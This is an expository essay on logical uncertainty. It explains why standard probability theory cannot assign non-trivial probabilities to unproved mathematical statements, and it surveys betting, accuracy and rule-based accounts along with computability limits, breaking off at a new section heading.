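# Probabilities for unproved statements and the revision of the reasoning rules behind them

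## What is logical uncertainty, and why does standard probability theory leave it out?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, including the results of computations that nobody has run. Someone can know every rule of arithmetic and still not know whether a particular two-hundred-digit number is prime. Probability theory is the usual tool for handling uncertainty, but its standard laws assume a reasoner who has already worked out all such consequences, so they cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Philosophers and statisticians have known about this gap since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it.

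One example is enough to show the difficulty. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Is the googolth decimal digit of pi odd? An entry in the wiki of an online forum, LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, gives the answer most people would give: the probability is 0.5. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gets to the same place by giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, five of which are odd. Yet nothing random is going on. The definition of pi fixes the digit, and anyone with enough computing time could work it out. (Nobody has even proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in pi in the long run, so the 1/10 does not rest on a theorem either.)

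Mathematicians often estimate how likely an unproved statement is to be true. Before trying any divisions, they can reasonably give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near a googol. They also revise their confidence in open conjectures, such as the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. In *Logical Induction* (2016), they ask how much the bound should have raised it, which standard probability theory cannot answer.

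### Why a coherent reasoner must already know the digit

A sentence is a statement in a formal language. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. It has no symbol for pi, but one can code programs as numbers, so "the googolth digit of pi is odd" can be expressed as a sentence about what a certain program outputs.

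A probability function P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, which Yuan states for sentences as follows:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence.
- Logically equivalent sentences have equal probability.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Substituting ⊤ for A in the last law gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1. The laws also imply that if B follows from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B). In that case A is equivalent to "A and B", so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative.

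Conditioning is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. When someone learns E, their new probability of A is their old probability of A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number raises their probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

Now take a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and ask about the googolth digit.

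1. The digit is computable. A known program prints the digits of pi in order, and it reaches the googolth after a finite, though enormous, number of steps.
2. So the true answer is provable. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to verify each step of a finite computation, and strung together the verifications form a proof of "the digit is odd" or of "the digit is even", whichever is true.
3. So the true answer gets probability 1. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Their conjunction has probability 1, the answer follows from it, and P(A) ≤ P(B) does the rest.

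The laws of probability require a true claim about a digit of pi to get probability 1 and a false one to get 0, so assigning 0.5 breaks them whatever the digit is. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

This idealisation is called logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of one's beliefs. It does little harm in textbook cases. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that when the question is whether a coin is biased, there are few hypotheses and possible results, and anyone who understands the setup can see how they bear on each other. These cases still rely on the assumption, because one has to know what a hypothesis implies to say how probable some evidence is on that hypothesis. When the question is the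 value of a distant digit of pi, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, because the digit follows from the definition of pi.

Coherence does allow some doubt about mathematics. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, by which coherent probabilities amount to a distribution of weight over the models of the axioms, which are the structures in which the axioms hold. A sentence that is true in some models and false in others can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The claim that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions is one such sentence, because the axioms, if consistent, do not settle it. The digit of pi is the same in every model. The laws therefore allow doubt about sentences that the axioms do not settle, but not about those whose proofs are still undiscovered, which is nearly the reverse of what a working mathematician needs.

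Assigning 0.5 by hand and keeping the rest of probability theory does not work either. In an example from LessWrong, a reasoner gives probability 0.5 to the false claim about a digit's parity. In classical logic a contradiction implies anything, so the false claim, together with the rest of arithmetic, implies that a bet on the digit will pay $1 billion. The bet is then worth at least $500 million, and the reasoner should pay that much for it.

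Conditioning doesn't help either. If T is a theorem, then P(T) = 1, so learning T leaves the probability of A unchanged: P(A given T) = P(A). *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth*, states this objection bluntly. If a conjecture or its negation is a theorem, the conjecture's probability is already 1 or 0 and there is nothing to learn. If neither is a theorem, the probability may lie in between, but no new theorem will change it. The post considers leaving hard conjectures without a probability and bracketing them between easier sentences that have one, but the easier sentences all have probability 0 or 1, so the bracket gives almost no information.

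This criticism of the standard theory seems right. It may also count against every attempt to put probabilities on conjectures, depending on how much of the theory one is willing to give up. *Bayesianism in Math* holds that anyone who drops closure under deduction is no longer talking about what "probability" has meant for a century. Most people who work on logical uncertainty accept that consequence. They have a further reason to drop closure, since no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic.

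### Savage's bet

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a problem with his own theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. With $10 at stake and $1,000 of computer time needed to find the digit, any sensible person would guess. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would lead to paradox.

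In a reply that begins from this passage, the philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the same problem arises for any consequence of what a person knows, not just the digit.

Savage's question has two parts that are easy to confuse. First, even if thinking took no effort, a reasoner who has not finished a calculation needs a probability to bet with in the meantime, and standard probability theory offers only the one that the finished calculation would give. Second, when thinking takes effort, the reasoner must decide whether to continue, and that decision depends on what the calculation is likely to show, which is also logically uncertain. This threatens a paradox, because working out exactly what further thinking is worth may take more thinking than the original problem.

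### The betting argument for coherence

The main obstacle to dropping the law that causes the trouble is an argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that incoherent beliefs leave a person open to a sure loss. The argument treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives S a probability of 0.7 should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true and nothing otherwise. A set of such trades that loses money however things turn out is called a Dutch book.

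The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, has an example with two bets. A person gives S a probability of 0.51 and gives not-S a probability of 0.51 as well. A bookie sells this person both tickets, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one of them pays, so the person gets back $1 and has lost two cents for certain. Every violation of the laws of probability allows some book of this kind, and in the 1950s John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved a converse: prices that obey the laws are safe from any finite book. (Related arguments concern bets placed at different times and bear on how beliefs should change.)

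To make that profit, the bookie only needs to know that S and not-S cannot both be true. The case of pi is different. Suppose a reasoner gives "odd" and "even" a probability of 0.5 each, so the prices add up to 1, and a bookie trades at those prices.

| Bookie's trade | Bookie's gain if the digit is odd | Bookie's gain if the digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the "odd" ticket for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
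| Buys the "even" ticket for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Buys both for $1.00 | $0 | $0 |

One of the two columns describes a logically impossible outcome. If the digit is odd, buying the "odd" ticket earns 50 cents in every logically possible world, so on a strict reading of the argument, the reasoner has accepted a Dutch book. But the bookie hasn't computed the digit either, and neither party can tell which ticket guarantees the gain without first doing the calculation that the reasoner lacked the resources to do. A bookie who buys the wrong ticket is certain to lose 50 cents, and one who buys both earns nothing.

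How much the argument proves therefore depends on what "sure" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its article on the argument that if "sure" means foreseeable, a person can give positive probability to a necessary falsehood without facing a sure loss. The article also credits the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara with observing that making book against someone may require knowing a very complicated logical truth. That knowledge can be computed for the digit of pi, but no method decides for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

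The article's discussion of forced bets makes the demand look even odder. Suppose a person must post a price on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A price of 0.5 always leaves them open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A price of 0 or 1, picked blindly, might be correct and so avoid one. As a guide to belief, avoiding Dutch books therefore favors reckless guessing over a number that reflects the evidence.

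Pettigrew, building on Hacking's reply to Savage, identifies the hidden assumption. A loss is sure if it happens in every world in a given set, and the standard argument uses only the logically possible worlds. Pettigrew and Hacking would instead use the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For example, a first-year student who is about to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, with a truth table has not yet ruled out a world in which the formula fails. It is not irrational for the student to be unsure of the formula at first and to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

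On this view, the laws of probability apply gradually, as a person discovers how sentences are logically related. Suppose someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is "A or B". As far as the person knows, all eight combinations of true and false are possible, so no assignment of probabilities leads to a sure loss. When the person notices what C is, four combinations drop out, and C must now be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the two added together. If the person then works out that A and B exclude each other, the probability of C must equal that sum. Someone who has ruled out everything that logic rules out must be fully coherent, and Pettigrew still defends full coherence as a requirement on ideal agents with no limits on computation.

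This removes the objection to 0.5 but gives no reason to choose it. Someone who has excluded neither parity is just as safe from a sure loss with a probability of 0.99 for "odd". Garrabrant and colleagues similarly object that proposals to suspend the laws until somebody finds a proof leave open what the probabilities should be before then.

### Two ways of not knowing an output

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer whose program the observer knows. If the input came from a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty about the output is empirical, and the observer can resolve it only by looking. If the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and the observer has not worked it out, the uncertainty is logical. The observer has no outside fact left to observe, and thinking alone can and should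 change their beliefs about the output.

The laws of probability handle the coin well because heads and tails both describe consistent worlds, so probability can be divided between them. According to LessWrong, someone who has seen heads can still easily imagine that the toss came up tails. It is much harder to imagine a world in which a digit of pi is different, and keeping the rest of arithmetic unchanged in that world leads to a contradiction.

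In practice the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. A forecaster may not know today's exact temperatures and may also not have run the equations that predict tomorrow's from them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the usual idealised reasoner with Alexei, an imaginary video-game player. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows which inputs to a given game produce which outputs. A real reasoner is part of the world it thinks about and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold even one complete and accurate model of it. *Embedded Agency* lists combining logic with probability among the open problems for a theory of such reasoners.

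The digit of pi raises three questions. The first is what the 0.5 means, since nothing random produced the digit and one of the two parities is impossible. It might be only a best guess, or it might also express the rule that produced it, such as treating all ten digits alike when no pattern is known. The second is how the number should change when the reasoner thinks for longer without observing anything, since conditioning on a theorem doesn't change a coherent reasoner's probabilities. The third is whether, if longer thought can also change the rules the reasoner uses to assign probabilities, anyone can describe that process exactly, in a form that a computer could carry out, and set limits to it.

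## Does a probability for an unproved statement express a best guess, or also the rules behind it?

Nearly everyone agrees on the probability that a distant digit of pi has a given value, because the only rule that comes to mind is to treat the ten digits alike. The meaning of such a probability is easier to see when two sensible rules disagree, as they do about the first digit of a very large number.

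### Two rules for a first digit

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, a 2015 paper by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, uses a suitable sequence built from the number 3 with Donald Knuth's arrow notation. In this notation, one arrow means raising to a power, and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation. One arrow gives 3³, or 27. Two arrows give 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and no known method could find the first digit of the result in practice. One can then ask whether the number with ten arrows begins with a 1.

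Someone who treats the nine possible first digits alike gives a first digit of 1 a probability of 1/9, or 0.111. Someone who applies Benford's law gives it log₁₀(2), or 0.301. Benford's law describes the first digits in many kinds of data, where about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The 0.301 can be derived by writing a number as 10 to the power k + f, where k is whole and f lies between 0 and 1. The value of k determines how many digits the number has, and f determines what the digits are. The first digit is 1 exactly when f is below log₁₀(2), which has probability 0.301 if every value of f is equally likely.

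Mathematicians have proved that this is the long-run share for the powers of 2. Three of the first ten (16, 128 and 1,024) begin with 1. Nobody has proved anything similar for the arrow sequence.

Both reasoners rely on a symmetry, one among the digits and the other among the values of f. They know the same things about the digit and differ only in the rule they apply. The first may even know the theorem about powers of 2 but doubt that it carries over.

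Either rule can fail when the numbers are written in base 3. Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, which in base 3 is a 1 followed by zeros, so the correct probability for "it begins with 1" is 1. Equal treatment of the two possible first digits, 1 and 2, gives 0.5, and the base-3 version of Benford's law gives 0.631. Anyone who notices the short proof should drop both rules.

Garrabrant and co-authors made the decimal version into a test. A program passes if its probabilities for "the first digit is 1" approach log₁₀(2) along the sequence. A program that always prints 0.301 would also pass, so passing means little unless the program reached the value by a general method.

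### The number as a betting price

The simplest view is that 0.301 is only the price at which someone would buy or sell a ticket on the statement. Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, finds support for this view in Bruno de Finetti, for whom only uncertainty mattered, regardless of whether the answer was already determined or known to somebody else. De Finetti applied this to the seventh digit of pi as well as the billionth. A person may have checked the digit and still be unsure, because the check could contain an error or their memory of it could be doubtful.

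Corfield tries the idea on an easier statement. Someone who gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.6 should give "7 × 13 = 91" no more than 0.4. Is this person irrational, or do they just need to see the multiplication and revise their probabilities? Corfield points out that losing a bet to someone who knows more doesn't prove irrationality, whether the bet is about mathematics, physics or the date of an election. Still, it would be unwise to post odds on a decidable statement on a mathematics bulletin board.

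De Finetti's betting argument makes this permission hard to defend, because on a strict reading the only safe price for a digit of pi is its actual value. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) start from Savage's problem, which they state as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing". They review two existing answers. One drops the requirement that the sentences with probabilities be closed under "and", "or" and "not". The other uses I. J. Good's "statistician's stooge", an imaginary assistant who withholds part of the evidence, but this conflicts with the principle that people should use all the evidence they have.

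Their own proposal is to accept that such prices are incoherent and to measure how incoherent they are, by comparing the loss that a bookie can guarantee with the size of the bets. Someone who prices "the first digit is 1" at 30 cents loses 30 cents on a $1 ticket if the digit is something else, and 70 cents if it is a 1. This treats mathematical uncertainty as a measurable departure from coherence, whereas the standard theory only forbids it. The measure is useful for comparing prices whose logical relations are plain, but it cannot help anyone choose between 0.111 and 0.301, because finding out which is closer to coherent requires knowing the digit.

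MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also begins with fair bets and thinks they define a degree of belief equally well for mathematics and the weather. But MacFie argues that nobody can usefully assess a probability for one question alone, because the best number for a true statement is 1 and somebody can always write that answer into a program by hand. An assessment has to judge a method over a whole class of questions.

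The Brier score is a scoring rule equal to the squared difference between a probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

| Rule | Score if the digit is 1 | Score if it is not | Average if 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, 0.111 | 0.790 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Benford's law, 0.301 | 0.489 | 0.091 | 0.210 |

Equal treatment will probably score better on a single number, even if one accepts Benford's law, because the first digit is probably not 1. Over many numbers, Benford's law scores better on average if their first digits follow it. That average also depends on which numbers are included, and MacFie lists this choice among the reasons such probabilities remain partly subjective. Judging each method by its worst case doesn't remove the problem, because the best policy is then to answer 0.5 to every question, unless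 one can solve the questions exactly.

Kurt Gödel considered the statement that, for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digit of pi is not zero. He held that its probability approaches 1 as people check larger and larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked for which n the probability would exceed 0.999. His question likewise has no answer without a method for turning checked cases into probabilities.

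So even an account that starts from prices needs rules to judge whether a price is good. This doesn't show that the rules are part of the belief, because a person's belief could be just a price, while the rule is what critics assess.

### What the reasoner has not yet ruled out

A bare price view also puts no constraint on how a person's prices fit together. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012), Ian Hacking proposed that prices must respect the logical relations the person has noticed, a constraint Pettigrew later developed. Corfield describes how weak the article's most realistic standard is, since it allows that a man may know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because he has never put the two together. Without some such allowance, Corfield observes, mathematicians should always have given Fermat's Last Theorem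 at least the probability they gave to the axioms of set theory, even decades before Andrew Wiles proved it.

Besides the betting argument, Pettigrew gives one from accuracy. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of S and "not S" is true but gives each a probability of 0.51. Whichever is true, the two Brier scores add up to 0.5002, whereas giving each 0.50 would bring the total down to 0.5, and a lower score is more accurate. The second pair of numbers is therefore more accurate in every world the person still considers possible, so the first pair can't be justified. Such an improvement exists whenever someone's probabilities clash with logical relations they have noticed. If they haven't noticed the relations, the argument doesn't apply, because for any rival set of numbers there is some world they still consider possible in which the original numbers do at least as well.

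This account seems right about which combinations of probabilities a person may hold. But it doesn't select a probability for the first digit, just as it didn't for the parity of a digit of pi. The two reasoners have ruled out exactly the same possibilities, so the account allows 0.111 and 0.301 equally. Any difference between a sensible number and an arbitrary one must come from something else.

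### How long the reasoner has thought

Good called a probability that can change through thinking alone a "dynamic probability", and he applied the idea to chess. The rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, but a player who analyses the position further should change their probability of a win many times before reaching that answer. On this view, a probability is incomplete without the amount of thinking that went into it, as in "0.7 after three minutes".

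In his 2004 account of reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman assumes that a person works with a limited set of sentences at any time. The person's probabilities must obey the laws of probability only as far as deductions within that set can reach, so they need not yet reflect a proof that uses sentences outside it. Adding sentences adds constraints, so the probabilities may have to change as the set grows.

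MacFie uses computing resources in a similar way and writes p(· | S) for the probabilities available to someone with resources S. Knowledge gained by computing plays the role that information plays in the Bayesian formula. This rules out ideal methods that no computer can carry out, and MacFie gives the example of Solomonoff induction, which learns by weighing all possible programs. A theory of mathematical uncertainty has to trade quality against the computing resources used, and an uncomputable method ignores those resources.

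Pettigrew relies on Good's theorem about the value of information to argue that people should keep reasoning when they expect the improvement in their decisions to outweigh the cost. He doesn't think the theory needs a fixed stock of sentences or a maximum length of proof. By his standard, the bettor in Savage's problem is right to guess when the computation costs more than the prize. A logic teacher can be criticized for doubting a simple tautology, but a beginner, who would need much more effort to check it, may not be.

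These accounts explain how a reasoner's probability can rightly change without any new observation, but they don't determine a single probability for a given amount of thinking time. Equal treatment and Benford's law both take a few seconds to apply, so the probability after ten seconds depends on how the reasoner uses that time.

### Good rules as what makes a number rational

*Rational Credence Through Reasoning* (Dogramaci 2018) focuses on the rules. It starts from a distinction that Bayesians tend to neglect, between having good support for a belief and holding it rationally. A scientific study may support the belief that coffee is healthy, but a reader who disregards the study and believes this out of wishful thinking does not hold the belief rationally. The same can happen with a probability. Two people might both assign the first-digit statement a probability of 0.301, one because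 of Benford's law and the other because they consider 301 lucky, and the laws of probability would not distinguish between them.

Dogramaci proposes that a probability is rational if, and because, the reasoning that led to it followed the correct rules. These rules are permissions. Dogramaci agrees with Gilbert Harman that filling one's mind with trivial consequences would be worse than pointless, and concludes that nobody has a general duty to infer everything that follows from what they know, so rationality does not require logical omniscience. A permission becomes a duty only when the person takes, or ought to take, an interest in the conclusion.

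Dogramaci states a few of the rules:

- Anyone who knows p (or, in a stricter version, grasps a proof of it) may become certain of p.
- Anyone who knows that p and q exclude each other may set the probability of "p or q" to the sum of the two.
- In the same situation, they may instead adjust the probabilities of p and q to match the one they already have for "p or q".

A fallible rule that infers the probability of a single case from the frequency in a group gives a probability of 1/10 to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is a 2. If a calculation then shows that the digit is a 2, the first rule on the list replaces 1/10 with certainty. The base-3 proof affects the first-digit estimates in the same way. Dogramaci is open to the idea that someone who followed the right rules without rest or error would end up with coherent probabilities, but nobody has reason to try.

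Conditioning, at least in its usual role as a response to new observations, cannot guide reasoning that uses no new evidence. Dogramaci cites Julia Staffel's point that much reasoning with degrees of belief is like this.

Dogramaci and Pettigrew disagree over whether the older approach needed replacing. Dogramaci had objected elsewhere that a requirement to be certain only of what one has no remaining way to doubt is empty, because for any statement there could be someone who hasn't ruled out its being false. Pettigrew answers that this shows only that there is no statement everyone must be certain of. Someone who has derived a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and can still violate the requirement if a lapse leads them to assign it a probability of 0.5. Pettigrew is right about this, but the reply defends a constraint on probabilities and doesn't address where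 they come from, which is what Dogramaci wants to explain.

Dogramaci's account is also incomplete. Its second and third rules can conflict, since one changes the total to fit the parts and the other changes the parts to fit the total. Dogramaci admits having no general answer about which to follow. The paper concentrates on rules that cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and mostly leaves fallible rules to others. Equal treatment and Benford's law are both fallible, so the theory implies that the choice between them matters but provides no way to make it.

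Dogramaci also leaves the rules out of what a person believes. On this view, someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.30 believes that its chance is 0.30 relative to a body of evidence. The rules explain why that belief is rational. Dogramaci counts the belief as rational even if the reasoner has forgotten the premises that led to it.

### Two people who both say 0.30

Two people might each give a probability that a distant term of another fast-growing sequence begins with a 1. A computer can work out the sequence's early terms with some effort. The first person has looked at ten terms, found that three begin with 1, and says 0.30. The second has looked at none, applies Benford's law, and says 0.30 after rounding. Because their probabilities match, they would pay the same for a ticket that pays out if the distant term begins with a 1.

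The computer then works out ten more terms, and five of them begin with 1. The person who counts now has 8 cases in 20 and moves to 0.40. The person who uses Benford's law stays at 0.30, because if the law holds for this sequence and the terms behave like independent draws, five or more 1s in ten terms will turn up about 15% of the time.

Nobody could have predicted from the two estimates of 0.30 alone that one person would change theirs and the other would not. Knowing that the first person was counting would not have been enough either. If that person's 0.30 had come from 30 cases in 100, the same ten terms would have produced 35 in 110, or 0.32. Predicting the change requires both the rule and the record it has been applied to. A person who remembers the 0.30 but has lost the count may still be rational by Dogramaci's standard, but cannot work out the next number.

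People who assign probabilities to unproved statements are usually still working on them, and how they would respond to the next result seems as much a part of their opinion as their current probability. On this view, 0.30 is an incomplete report of what they believe, though it would be complete if a belief were only a readiness to bet on one statement at one moment. One remedy is to state the grounds beside the number, as in proposals that attach each estimate to a list of arguments.

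### Are the rules already in the conditional probabilities?

A Bayesian can answer that a belief has always meant more than one number. Its full description also includes conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the later term begins with 1 given that five of the next ten do. That probability is 0.40 for the person who counts and still 0.30 for the person who uses Benford's law. On this view, a "rule" is just a summary of all such probabilities.

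The answer works in cases like this one, and Pierre-Simon Laplace set a famous precedent, which the philosopher Colin Howson recounts. Laplace supposed that nothing is known about how often an event happens, and spread probability evenly over all possible frequencies. If the event has happened r times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is then (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.33 for 3 cases in 10 and 0.41 for 8 in 20. Laplace did not have to add a rule for counting, because the rule follows from the conditional probabilities.

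A slightly different starting distribution, which already includes the first ten terms, reproduces the numbers in the example exactly. It starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.40 after five 1s in the next ten terms. The person who uses Benford's law corresponds to a distribution with all its weight on 0.301, which no run of digits can shift. A Bayesian can also represent someone who gives each rule half the weight. Five 1s in ten terms has a probability of 0.105 under the first distribution and 0.104 under the second, so the weights hardly change and the new probability is about 0.35.

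But the calculation treats each term as if it could turn out either way, like a ball drawn from an urn, and standard coherence forbids this for a computable digit. So the answer requires the wider set of possibilities that Hacking and Pettigrew allow, and the person must have a probability for every relevant combination of results. If each of twenty terms may or may not begin with 1, there are 1,048,576 combinations. If only the number of 1s matters, 21 probabilities are enough, but a person who sees that the order is irrelevant and fills in the rest with a formula is using a rule. In practice people have the formula, and the table of probabilities exists only in the sense that somebody could work it out.

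Pettigrew shows that some people lack the conditional probabilities altogether. Recall the person with opinions about A, B and C who hasn't noticed that C is "A or B". Suppose the three probabilities are 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. These three numbers don't settle how likely each of the eight combinations of true and false is. Nor does the person have any opinion about the statement "C is 'A or B'", so there is nothing to condition on. Pettigrew's norm for such cases, superconditioning, asks only that the old and new probabilities fit some way of spreading weight over the eight combinations, with the weight of the excluded ones removed and the rest scaled up. Different ways of spreading it give different results:

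| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before noticing what C is | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| After, if all the weight was already on combinations where C matches "A or B" | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| After, if the weights treated A, B and C as independent | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Both results satisfy the norm. The person's three probabilities do not determine the choice between them, so that choice must depend on something more.

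Learning a new rule raises the same problem. Suppose the person who treated the nine first digits alike reads the argument for Benford's law for the first time and changes their probability from 0.111 to 0.301. They did not already have a conditional probability of 0.301 given that the argument is good, because they learned what the argument implies about first digits only by reading it. Conditioning on E leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged (a property called rigidity), so it can only use implications the reasoner has already worked out. A reasoner who had worked out the implications of every possible argument would be uncertain about very little mathematics.

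## Can a computable reasoner treat theorems as ordinary evidence?

A coherent reasoner gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, so conditioning on a theorem changes nothing. A reasoner could instead begin without knowing most theorems and condition on each one when somebody proves it, as a doctor conditions on a test result. Any reasoner that runs on a computer has to begin this way, because no program can compute probabilities that already take every theorem into account.

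### Probabilities that follow arithmetical truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for an inductive logic, a theory that assigns probabilities to hypotheses based on evidence. Its language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities must be accessible. Putnam compared such a logic to the design of a learning machine. In the preprint *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic and the second to require, ideally, that a program can compute the probabilities. They show that the two conditions conflict.

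In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir made an early attempt to meet both. They added empirical terms to the language of arithmetic to express sentences such as "the fiftieth swan is white", and let the arithmetical symbols refer to the ordinary whole numbers. Every true sentence of arithmetic then has probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it.

No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to write a formula that picks out exactly those sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. Arithmetic can define every computable function and many uncomputable ones, so these probabilities are far from computable.

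Gaifman and Snir proposed calling a probability function definable if a formula fixes its values on simple empirical sentences, because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain nothing from arithmetic except names for numbers, which defeats the purpose of having a rich language.

The difficulty comes from Gaifman's condition, a rule about statements of the form "every number has property F". The probability of such a statement must be the limit of the probability that 0 has F, that 0 and 1 both have it, that 0, 1 and 2 all have it, and so on. The rule is desirable because it helps a reasoner learn general hypotheses from their instances. Someone who sees more and more black ravens, and no ravens of any other colour, should become ever more confident that all ravens are black. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter,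 Lloyd and colleagues (2012) looked for an initial probability function, or prior, that could learn this way. They proved that a prior can learn every hypothesis that could be true in a world where any exception to a general claim has a name, if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives each of those hypotheses a positive probability. They also proved that such priors exist.

In pure arithmetic, a reasoner who satisfies Gaifman's condition must already know every truth about the whole numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite calculation settles each case, so a coherent reasoner gives each case probability 1 or 0. If every case holds, the probability that the first n cases all hold is 1 for every n, and Gaifman's condition then gives the conjecture probability 1. If any case fails, the conjecture gets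 probability 0. Mercier and colleagues prove that every sentence of arithmetic likewise gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

### Why no program can give every theorem probability 1

Ordinary coherence is a weaker demand, which requires probability 1 only for the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute a coherent probability function either. Their proof uses the function to build a complete consistent extension of arithmetic, which is a set of sentences that contains every theorem, includes either S or "not S" for each sentence S, and has no contradictions.

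1. Suppose a program computes the probabilities to any accuracy, and list all the sentences of arithmetic in order.
2. The probabilities of the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Compute both more and more accurately until one is clearly above zero, and keep that one.
3. Go on to the second sentence. Either it or its negation must have a positive probability together with what has been kept, so the same search finds one to keep. Repeat this for every sentence on the list.
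4. The kept sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, because a combination that Peano arithmetic refutes has probability 0. For the same reason, the negation of a theorem never gets in.

So a program that computed the probabilities could also compute the extension, and could then sort sentences in a way that Kurt Gödel's methods rule out. Call a sentence refutable if its negation is a theorem. A sorter is a program that always halts, outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, and may output either for the rest. For any supposed sorter, one can construct a sentence D that amounts to "the sorter outputs 'no' for D". If the sorter does output "no", Peano arithmetic can prove this, because the computation is finite. D is then a theorem, and the output should have been "yes". If the sorter outputs "yes", Peano arithmetic can prove that too, so D is refutable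 and the output should have been "no". Both outputs are wrong, so no sorter exists and no program can compute the probabilities.

People working on logical uncertainty already knew that coherent probabilities are uncomputable. The preprint adds an explanation of which assumptions make them furthest from computable, and how close to computable they can get.

### Values that settle only in the limit

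The closest approach is a function that is computable in the limit, meaning that for each sentence, a program prints an endless series of guesses that approach the correct probability. The user cannot tell how close the latest guess is.

Mercier and colleagues build such a function from an idea of the logician Solomon Feferman. The construction goes through the sentences in order and keeps each one unless the axioms and the sentences kept so far refute it. A program can't check this directly, because the search for a refutation may never end. But it can search for a million steps, keep whatever it has failed to refute, and then start again with a billion steps. If the longer search finds a refutation, the program drops the refuted sentence and redoes its choices about the sentences after it. It revises its choice about each sentence only finitely many times.

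The resulting function gives every sentence a probability of 1 or 0, so conditioning would have no effect. A weighted average of several such functions, each built from different empirical assumptions, gives some sentences intermediate probabilities, which conditioning can change. Its conditional probabilities are also computable in the limit, since each is a ratio of two limits.

None of this helps someone who needs a probability today, because the program may print 0.93 for a thousand years before moving to 0.02. The 0.93 isn't even a lower bound. It would be if the program's guesses only ever rose, but no such program can exist, because a lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A, and the two together would make the probability computable. Mercier and colleagues contrast this case, which has no known rate of convergence, with statistics, where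 people rightly trust results about infinitely large samples because they often know how fast the estimates converge.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) also object that earlier algorithms that approach coherence in the limit, including one by Abram Demski, can assign arbitrary probabilities until the computation in question has run. They propose a stricter test: if a fast program lists only theorems, the probability an algorithm gives the n-th theorem at stage n must approach 1, even if the theorems' shortest proofs grow in length far faster than n. Logical induction, a later proposal, also uses a sequence of computable probability assignments that are only approximately coherent.

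### Old evidence and Garber's remedy

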